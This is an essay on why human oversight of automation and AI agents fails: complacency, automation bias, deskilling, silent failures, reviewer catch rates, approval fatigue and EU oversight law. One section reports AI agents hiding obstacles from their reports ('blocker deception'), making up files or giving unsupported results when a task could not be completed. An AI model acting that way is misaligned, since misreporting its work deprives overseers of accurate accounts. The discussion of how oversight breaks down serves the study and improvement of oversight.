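An agent whose error rate changes more closely matches the variable group. The rate might change when the supplier releases a new version of the model, or when agent A receives a batch of gift-card requests just after Christmas. But the participants in the experiment could see the change, because seven faults appeared on the gauges in front of them during a bad block. A manager who learns of mistakes from the accounts a month later would have no reason to become more alert while they were happening.

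The failure rates were also much higher than those of most real automation. Even at its best, the computer missed one malfunction in eight, whereas the shop's agent mishandles 3 requests in 1,000. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could still cause harm when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) rejected an idea similar to making a machine less reliable from time to time to keep its operators alert. She argued that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often, even if the failures were deliberate.

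### Following the machine's advice, and its silence

Automation bias means acting on an automated aid's output, or failing to act because it gave none, despite available evidence to the contrary. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated flight in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

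On a few occasions the aid failed to report an event that a gauge showed. Students without an aid responded to 97% of these events, but students with one responded to only 59%. Failing to act because the automation gave no prompt is an error of omission. On other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students took it about 65% of the time. Acting on wrong advice from the automation is an error of commission.

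Both errors could occur at the shop. A clerk might let a double refund through because the agent raised no warning. The clerk might also refuse a fair claim on the agent's recommendation, even though the policy that allows the claim is open on the same screen.

The standard synthesis, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Experts and beginners are both susceptible. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

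Their model includes a feedback loop. When automation works, people check it less, so they notice fewer of its errors and it looks even more reliable. An overlooked error that causes no immediate harm therefore doesn't correct the habit of checking less, and may strengthen it.

But looking at the evidence is not always enough. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them copy readings into a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A rule that reviewers must open every case before approving it has the same weakness.

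### Losing track of the situation

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They had people make navigation decisions while an expert system helped them, and then made the system fail. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human experts.

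People who had relied on the automation knew less about the situation and took longer to decide once the automation was unavailable. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information, in which people who no longer had to make the decision did less with what they saw.

Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper of the same title, describes an older experiment in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Bainbridge had observed that operators of manual plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has not had that preparation.

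People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. She also describes a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true, since Autopilot frees drivers to look around or to daydream. But drivers who don't know when their awareness is low can't compensate by watching the road more closely.

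Endsley calls the general problem the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable and does more of the work, its operators become less likely to have the information they need and to be able to take over.

A more reliable machine can still be better overall, even if the operator catches a smaller share of its failures. In an invented example, a machine fails on 1 task in 100 and the operator catches 90% of the failures, so 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then improve the machine so that it fails on only 1 task in 1,000, but the operator now catches only 30% of the failures. The number of tasks that go wrong falls to 0.7 in 1,000, a reduction of 30%. A company that assumed the operator would still catch 90% would expect 0.1 in 1,000, a tenfold reduction.

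### Bainbridge's impossible task

Inattention, complacency and lost awareness all suggest that a better operator, or a less busy one, could do the job. Bainbridge went further and argued that the job itself could be impossible. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does.
2. An operator who is to judge those decisions needs an ability at least as good as the computer's.
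3. The operator therefore cannot judge them, and the plant has given its monitor an impossible task.

To support the second premise, she argued that a computer will make a fully specified decision faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. An operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator's sense of what is acceptable isn't a sound standard either.

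The first premise is often true of control systems, since no one could adjust a valve for hours as steadily as the temperature controller does. But companies also automate to save money. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate Bainbridge's point to cover a computer that does the job more reliably or more cheaply. If the shop uses its agent because staff are expensive, the argument doesn't apply, since any experienced clerk can tell whether a refund is due. It does apply if the agent writes better code than the programmers who review it.

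The second premise is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 does. The plant operator can't compute the valve's movements as the controller does, but can easily see whether the oil is too hot. Bainbridge herself recommended that automatic checks for operators' errors test the effects of their actions rather than how they carried them out. Her premise holds for decisions whose effects appear too late or take expert judgement to assess.

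The time available for checking also matters. Bainbridge ended her paper by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A programmer who can keep a pull request for a day is in a far better position than an operator with ten seconds to act. But longer checks can cancel out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Similarly, an agent that handles refunds saves a clerk no time if checking a refund takes as long as deciding it.

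This supports a narrower conclusion than Bainbridge's, that monitoring is impossible when the automation's decisions are better or faster than the operator's own and no one can check the results separately in time. Some work by language models meets both conditions, but a lot of it doesn't.

Bainbridge also overstated the evidence on vigilance. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. Mackworth's observers got worse at detecting signals, but they didn't stop detecting them. Bainbridge's advice to leave such monitoring to automatic alarms is still sensible given this weaker evidence.

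### Skills lost through disuse

When an operator notices a failure, someone has to take over, and Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes the ability to do so. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skill declines without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the plant.

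Knowledge also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. She recommended simulator practice for plants where operators could not regularly take manual control, though simulators can't teach them how to respond to faults nobody has anticipated.

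The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

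That is a relative fall of about a fifth, in a measure that matters to patients. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have lost the habit of searching as hard for one, which would be closer to complacency than to loss of skill. If so, the habit might return quickly once the software was gone. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

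Skill loss affects supervision even if nobody has to take over, because a reviewer needs the same knowledge to spot a mistake as to do the task. A clerk who has decided thousands of refunds will probably notice an odd one. In ten years, the shop may have only clerks who have never decided a refund without the agent, and Bainbridge's worry about the next generation would apply to them.

### A deterministic autopilot that surprised its crew

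Automation can surprise people even when it hasn't broken down and is working exactly as its designers intended. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such surprises among airline pilots in the 1990s and described them in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995).

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine interprets an instruction. A mode error occurs when someone acts as though the machine were in one mode while it is in another. Sarter and Woods found that professional pilots of highly automated aircraft often had gaps in their knowledge of the modes, especially in unusual situations. The pilots also missed mode changes, including some that the automation made on its own, for example when the aircraft reached a preset altitude.

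On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit high ground on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots may have confused two descent modes. A320 pilots used the same knob to set the descent as an angle or as a speed, depending on the mode. The display showed "−3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees in one mode and "−33" for 3,300 feet per minute in the other.

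The approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly 800 feet per minute at an airliner's approach speed. The aircraft descended about four times as fast. The investigators could not be certain of the cause, but considered it likely that the crew had either entered the right digits in the wrong mode or not noticed which mode was active.

The autopilot was deterministic, so a crew could have predicted the descent from the mode and the number, but only if they were right about the mode.

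Pilots sometimes don't know the machine's rules either. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, and Boeing insisted that pilots of those aircraft needed no further training. When the MAX entered service, pilots and airlines didn't know the software existed.

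Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty working with the automation and understanding what it was doing.

Cockpit surprises of this kind have a remedy, but it may not work for a language model. After the Strasbourg accident, Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits, so that "−3300" no longer looks like "−3.3". Engineers could do this because the autopilot has a limited number of modes and someone had written down what each one does, but nobody has a list of a language model's modes.

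### Old problems or new ones?

Researchers who compare generative AI with older automation disagree less about the facts than about which facts matter most. One view is that the old problems have returned, because operators become complacent when failures are rare, other work is waiting and missed checks seem to have no bad consequences. These conditions don't depend on whether a written rule or a trained network produced the output. Endsley agrees in part, writing that a new way of producing automated behaviour does not relieve the earlier concerns about workload, awareness and engagement.

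In *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Auste Simkute and colleagues argue that generative AI causes problems already seen with earlier automation. They attribute the loss of productivity some people experience when using AI to write or program to a shift from producing work to evaluating it, disrupted workflows, interruptions, and automation's tendency to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Researchers had seen all four problems in aviation and other fields decades earlier, and Bainbridge described the last in nearly the same terms in 1983.

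If this reading is right, organisations should assume that a busy reviewer will check less as the weeks pass without a visible mistake, and that a memo asking for greater care won't help. They can give reviewers breaks and feedback, and keep them doing some of the work by hand.

The other reading is that generative AI adds problems that the older research does not readily solve. Endsley's paper makes this case most fully. She starts with the mental model, a person's working idea of how a machine behaves. Pilots can build one from a manual and a simulator, but a machine-learning system has no distinct rules to put in a manual, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. Users have to build their mental model from experience, and it is often wrong. In one research programme that Endsley cites, people kept their wrong mental models even when the system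 gave explanations for its behaviour.

She adds that the system can change, so a correct picture of it goes out of date. She is describing systems that keep learning during use. Most language models don't, because their weights stay fixed between releases. But a supplier can replace one version with another overnight, with much the same effect on a user's expectations.

Her most distinctive point is that chatbots remove most of the cues people use to judge information, because they blend many sources into fluent prose. People usually consider the information's source, its age, and whether it is noisy or conflicts with something else. An operator learns to distrust the jumpy readings a worn sensor may give, but a chatbot's false sentences can be as smooth as its true ones, so on this view better writing makes the system harder to supervise.

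Another of her five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, is now largely outdated. She based it partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023, and much of what she wrote about its limits no longer applies to later models. Her other arguments don't depend on it, and some of them become stronger as models improve.

The two readings are compatible, and Endsley holds both. The older findings about people probably still apply, because they concern how people divide their attention when a machine is usually right. Many of the older remedies apply less well, because they rely on knowing the machine's rules in advance. For example, Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, which requires the designer to know what failure looks like.

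The experiments also measured only whether people checked available evidence that would have revealed the automation's errors. In the study of constant and variable reliability, anyone who looked could see the displaced pointer, and in Skitka's study the gauges were always right. But a clerk who carefully reads an agent's whole reply may find nothing in it to show that the return period is 60 days, not 30.

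## Obvious failures, silent failures and the review of plausible work

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. This went against graceful degradation, a quality engineers often admire, in which performance declines gradually instead of stopping. Comparisons of people and machines listed it as a human advantage, but she thought designers shouldn't aim for it in computers because it makes failures harder to notice.

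She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If scale slowly builds up on the oil cooler's tubes, the water carries away less heat. A controller that takes account of how long a gap has lasted will open the valve a little further each week to hold the oil at 120°F. The needle stays in the middle until the valve can open no further, and then the oil heats up. Bainbridge wanted the automation to monitor unusual movements of this kind too. For example, an alarm on the valve's position would reveal the scale weeks before the temperature did.

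### What makes a failure silent

An obvious failure produces a signal, such as an alarm, a crash or a failed test, that reaches the supervisor without anyone having to look for it. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and its output looks normal. A silent defect is an error in finished work that looks complete and triggers no alarm or failed check.

Both kinds of failure occur in deterministic and in variable systems.

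| | Obvious failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic system | A trip shuts the machine down when the oil gets too hot | A sensor sticks at 120°F and the needle stays in the middle |
| Variable system | The agent's new code crashes when a programmer runs it | The agent tells a customer that returns are open for 30 days instead of 60 |

Whether a failure is silent depends partly on the checks around the machine. If the agent refunds more than the price of a coat, the error is silent in a shop that never compares the two amounts, but obvious in one whose software blocks the payment. It also depends on who reads the output, since a customer who has just read the returns policy will spot the wrong deadline at once.

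### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a deterministic system that failed silently for a day and a half.

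About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed. The estimate didn't account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so the track on the screen stayed smooth and believable.

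The receiver's warnings were a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch's, and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them before the grounding. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

Finally, the receiver marked its data as invalid. The designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because they expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The main console therefore switched from satellite to estimated positions without any visible change.

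The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed almost exactly, and would have done so however far the ship had drifted.

Earlier GPS failures had been obvious because the map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded when the signal dropped out for a few minutes. According to the NTSB, the officers came to rely on that alarm instead of looking at the receiver's own display. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but this didn't help because they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen.

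A second, independent navigation system, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The depth alarm could have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected one, and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The next officer on watch couldn't find the following buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water straight ahead, the officer did nothing. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

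The NTSB called this a "silent" failure. It recommended remedies that would make such a failure obvious: alarms that continue until someone turns them off, autopilots that compare several independent receivers, and a systematic analysis of how each part could fail.

Engineers could prescribe these remedies because the receiver had detected its own failure, but its warning hadn't reached anyone. A wrong deadline in an agent's reply is a harder case because the system may not have detected any error. There may then be no warning to make louder, and someone has to find the error by examining the reply.

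### How people review code that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find such errors. They had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate Python programmers. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed.

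Participants had to get each function through automatic checks before handing it over. The researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality. The silently defective functions passed, while the visibly failing ones did not and had a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance equal to the charge instead of zero.

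Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap doesn't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they caught the defect (62% against 43%), as one would expect if they were reading and thinking.

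Participants readily identified the visible failures, though Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how many the participants repaired. A visible failure would have been hard to overlook because nobody could move on until the checks passed. The comparison shows how much a signal helps people notice an error, but provides little evidence of how well they repair it.

Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases involving a silent defect, so very few of the misses came from doing only those checks.

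| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

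More than half of the misses came after checks that weren't aimed at anything in particular. Only nine came after the participant had produced evidence of the defect. A team that required its programmers to "test" every pull request would get plenty of untargeted checks, and would record that everyone had complied.

The share of silent defects that programmers caught rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

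Feedback may have helped too. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three functions had performed, and the catch rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely learn so quickly that they have missed a defect.

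Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct function came in between. This is the most striking result, though also the least certain. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success may undo the effect, which would fit the older findings on complacency.

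However, the 11 cases came from six people. Participants who hadn't yet encountered the visible failure in that round caught 39%, so if the extra care had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not 9%. The low figure is probably partly due to chance, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The paper's overall totals also imply one more catch after a visible failure than these two groups contain. If that catch belongs among the 11, the rate doubles to 18%.

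The 39% average is not a general catch rate for human reviewers. Rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. In the hardest one to catch, the code treated back-to-back classes as overlapping because it used "<=" instead of "<". The researchers chose all six defects, the functions were short, and some participants said the stakes felt low. A programmer who knows the code and will have to maintain it might do better.

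A third of the agent's functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. Most real agents make fewer mistakes than that, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### When an agent leaves out the obstacle

Sometimes an agent meets an obvious obstacle and then writes a report that hides it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception".

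*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which other agents that couldn't complete a task gave unsupported results, substituted different sources or made up files.

Suppose the shop asks its agent to compare this month's refunds with the warehouse's list of returned goods, but the list is missing. The failure is obvious if the agent stops and reports the missing file, and silent if it uses last month's list and presents a tidy table. The Royal Majesty's receiver also replaced a missing source with an estimate, but it at least displayed "DR".

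This type of silent failure is easier to fix than most. The software that runs the agent can record the failed attempt to open the file, and the shop can set that software to display every failed step next to the agent's summary, so the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's account. This won't help if the agent opens the right policy and misreads it, because the software will have no failed step to record.

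### Counting the errors that get through

A reviewer's catch rate matters only in combination with the number of errors there are to catch. If N is the number of outputs, e the share that contain an error, and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, then

errors let through = N × e × (1 − c)

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Outputs | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors let through |
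|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Better agent, less attentive reviewer | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Better agent, reviewer who barely looks | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 45 |
| Better agent with three times the work, less attentive reviewer | 3,000 | 5% | 40% | 90 |

The better agent makes half as many errors, so the shop comes out ahead unless the reviewer now misses more than twice as large a share. The old reviewer missed 40%, and twice that is 80%, so the break-even catch rate is 20%. In general, for the same number of outputs, the better agent lets fewer errors through if

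new error rate ÷ old error rate < (1 − old catch rate) ÷ (1 − new catch rate)

If the error rate falls by a larger percentage than the reviewer used to catch, fewer errors get through even if the reviewer stops checking altogether. In this example, the reviewer used to catch 60% of errors and let through 40 in 1,000. An agent that made 70% fewer errors would let through 30 in 1,000 with no review at all. The loss of attention matters most when the error rate falls only modestly and the reviewer used to catch a large share of errors.

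The last row of the table shows a common way for the gain to disappear. A shop that trusts its agent more will probably give it more work. Each customer is then less likely to experience an error (3%, down from 4%), but the shop has more than twice as many errors to correct.

The catch rate can also fall without any change in the reviewer, if the remaining errors are harder to see. Suppose the old agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 70 obvious and 30 silent. The reviewer catches all of the obvious errors and 40% of the silent ones, so 18 get through. A new version makes only 60 errors in the same number of outputs, but 20 are obvious and 40 are silent. The reviewer, who is just as careful as before, now lets 24 through. The agent's error rate has fallen by 40%, but a third more errors reach customers.

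Developers could cause this shift without meaning to. Obvious errors are the easiest to find and fix, so the errors that remain after a round of improvements may well be mostly silent. A buyer comparing two versions should therefore ask what kinds of errors each makes, as well as how many.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. The shop's agent mishandles about six of its 2,000 requests a day. If a clerk reviews them all and catches half of the errors, three remain. But if the clerk also wrongly changes one in 500 of the correct decisions, that adds about four new errors, for a total of about seven, which is more than with no review. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling an agent the more accurate it is.

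Errors also differ in cost. A wrong refund of $180 costs less than a coding mistake that removes the tax from every sale. The shop can apply the formula separately to each type of error and multiply the result by that type's average cost. This may show that a reviewer's time is better spent on code than on refunds.

### Approving one request after another

An agent that asks permission for each step can require dozens of small decisions in an hour. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person approving is often also the user, who has to judge the safety of each step while wanting the task finished.

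The workload alone can make careful approval impossible. If one clerk had to approve all 2,000 of the shop's daily requests in an eight-hour day, the clerk would have about 14 seconds for each. If only refunds above $200 needed approval, and there were 100 a day, the clerk would have nearly five minutes for each.

Mitchell and colleagues don't report how often users of coding agents approve requests, but a high rate wouldn't prove fatigue. If 97% of an agent's proposed actions are sound, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. How often users reject the bad ones would be better evidence.

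In a position paper based on other people's research, Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this loop as a risk and have not shown that it is happening.

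They group their remedies under six headings. The examples here apply them to the shop.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The clerk records a decision on a large refund before seeing the agent's |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent pays small refunds by itself and groups related code changes for one review |
| Monitoring the reviewers | The shop plants known errors and counts how many the clerk catches |
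| Training and practice | Clerks regularly decide some refunds without the agent |
| Breaks and rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing and other work |
| Suitable roles and incentives | The reviewer has the right expertise and no target for the number of approvals |

The first two remedies work well together, but adding friction could backfire unless reviewers also have fewer decisions to make. If they had to answer a question before each of 2,000 approvals, they would soon click through the questions too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

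Planting errors lets the shop measure the catch rate, which it otherwise can't know without finding the errors its clerks missed, but the planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the programming experiment, a manager would have measured a catch rate of 75% by planting only the refund defect and 8% by planting only the wrong comparison sign. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal.

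One objection to their position is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a document from a search engine differs from giving an agent permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. They also cite brain recordings from people writing essays with a language model, but these are weak evidence about professionals supervising agents. The programming experiment gives the objection some support, since the catch rate nearly doubled after one round of feedback. But people can adapt this way only if they learn what they missed, and silent defects often stay hidden.

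Others argue that better tools will solve the problem by showing users the agent's reasoning and keeping fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that an explanation can be wrong or can lead users to trust the agent more than they should, and that no interface makes up for exhaustion or missing expertise. A 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians supports the point about explanations. The clinicians chose treatments less accurately when they received a wrong antidepressant recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

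A more ambitious objection is that better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures are unavoidable because different users want conflicting things. They also say that training on users' preferences may reward smooth and agreeable answers. Their answer seems right for high-stakes or irreversible actions. For low-stakes, reversible ones, a weaker version of the objection still holds, because once an agent makes few enough errors, reviewing every output can introduce more mistakes than it removes.

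### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software that ranks the shop's job applicants would.

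Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should therefore check the date in the current text.

Some of these requirements are much easier to meet than others. An engineer can add a stop button and test that it works. Keeping overseers alert to automation bias is harder, since instructions and training didn't reliably prevent the bias in the older experiments.

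In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examines the assumptions behind such requirements. The paper covers systems with fixed rules as well as AI, and does not offer a legal interpretation. The EDPS argues that organisations too readily assume that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, and that the person in charge will know what to do and have the authority and means to do it.

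Poland's employment service, for example, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices for the differences. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management wanted volume. Oversight failed even though the computer was applying a simple, predictable rule.

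The EDPS also objects to treating human oversight as a safety net for a defective system. Expecting someone to catch the errors can discourage an organisation from testing the system properly. If an organisation's staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises treating the system as though it made the decisions itself. For the shop, this would mean judging the agent by its error rate before review, and counting on a reviewer only for the share of errors the reviewer has been shown to catch.

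The EDPS draws on earlier research to list four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and the intention to do the job properly. The Polish advisers lacked real freedom to overrule the algorithm, and Robodebt's targets undermined the staff's intention to check.

The participants in the programming experiment had the first three, because they could edit the code, read every requirement and reject anything. Some may have lacked the fourth, since they said the tasks felt unimportant. But most did try to check, and they still missed 61% of the silent defects. Although they could see everything they needed, they often didn't know which example to try.

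## Correctness: specifications, test oracles and checking each output

Makers of aircraft software derive tests from written requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. This method works for programs that people write line by line, but much of it fails for trained models.

### How aviation shows that software is correct

The main guidelines for airborne software are DO-178, from the US standards organisation RTCA. Developers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements and then write the code. They record which code carries out each requirement and which tests check it. They can then find any requirement that is unverified because it has no test, and any code that meets no requirement and so shouldn't be on the aircraft.

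The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the number of objectives that developers must meet at each level of DO-178B. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and keeps the same levels with slightly different numbers of objectives.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Required coverage of the code |
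|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 57 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Statement coverage means the tests run every statement in the code. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

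Suppose a trip should shut down a machine if the machine is running and its oil is either too hot or at too low a pressure. Four tests are enough for level A.

| Test | Running? | Too hot? | Pressure too low? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do nothing |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do nothing |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Shut down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the machine is running, tests 1 and 3 only in temperature, and tests 3 and 4 only in pressure. Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. But if a programmer had written the pressure comparison backwards, so that the code treated normal pressure as low, the software would pass tests 1 and 2 and fail tests 3 and 4.

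Coverage of this kind still misses some errors. In the programming experiment, the hardest defect to catch was a "<=" that should have been "<". Tests can make that comparison come out both true and false without trying two equal values.

Formal verification can cover every input at once. Engineers write the specification and a description of the software in a mathematical language, and a tool generates or checks a proof that the software meets the specification. Rushby lists several ways this can mislead. The engineers may have translated a requirement wrongly or left part of it out. Their assumptions may contradict each other, which makes it possible to prove anything from them, including that an unsafe design is safe. Or the requirements themselves may be wrong, which he considers the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He therefore distinguishes correct software, which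 meets its requirements, from perfect software, which will never fail in use, and discusses how to estimate the probability that a program is perfect.

Determinism makes all this testing more useful. A deterministic program that passes a test will pass it again as long as the software and its environment stay the same. Engineers can therefore rerun thousands of old tests after every change and attribute any new failure to that change. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, so it may fail a test it passed before by chance.

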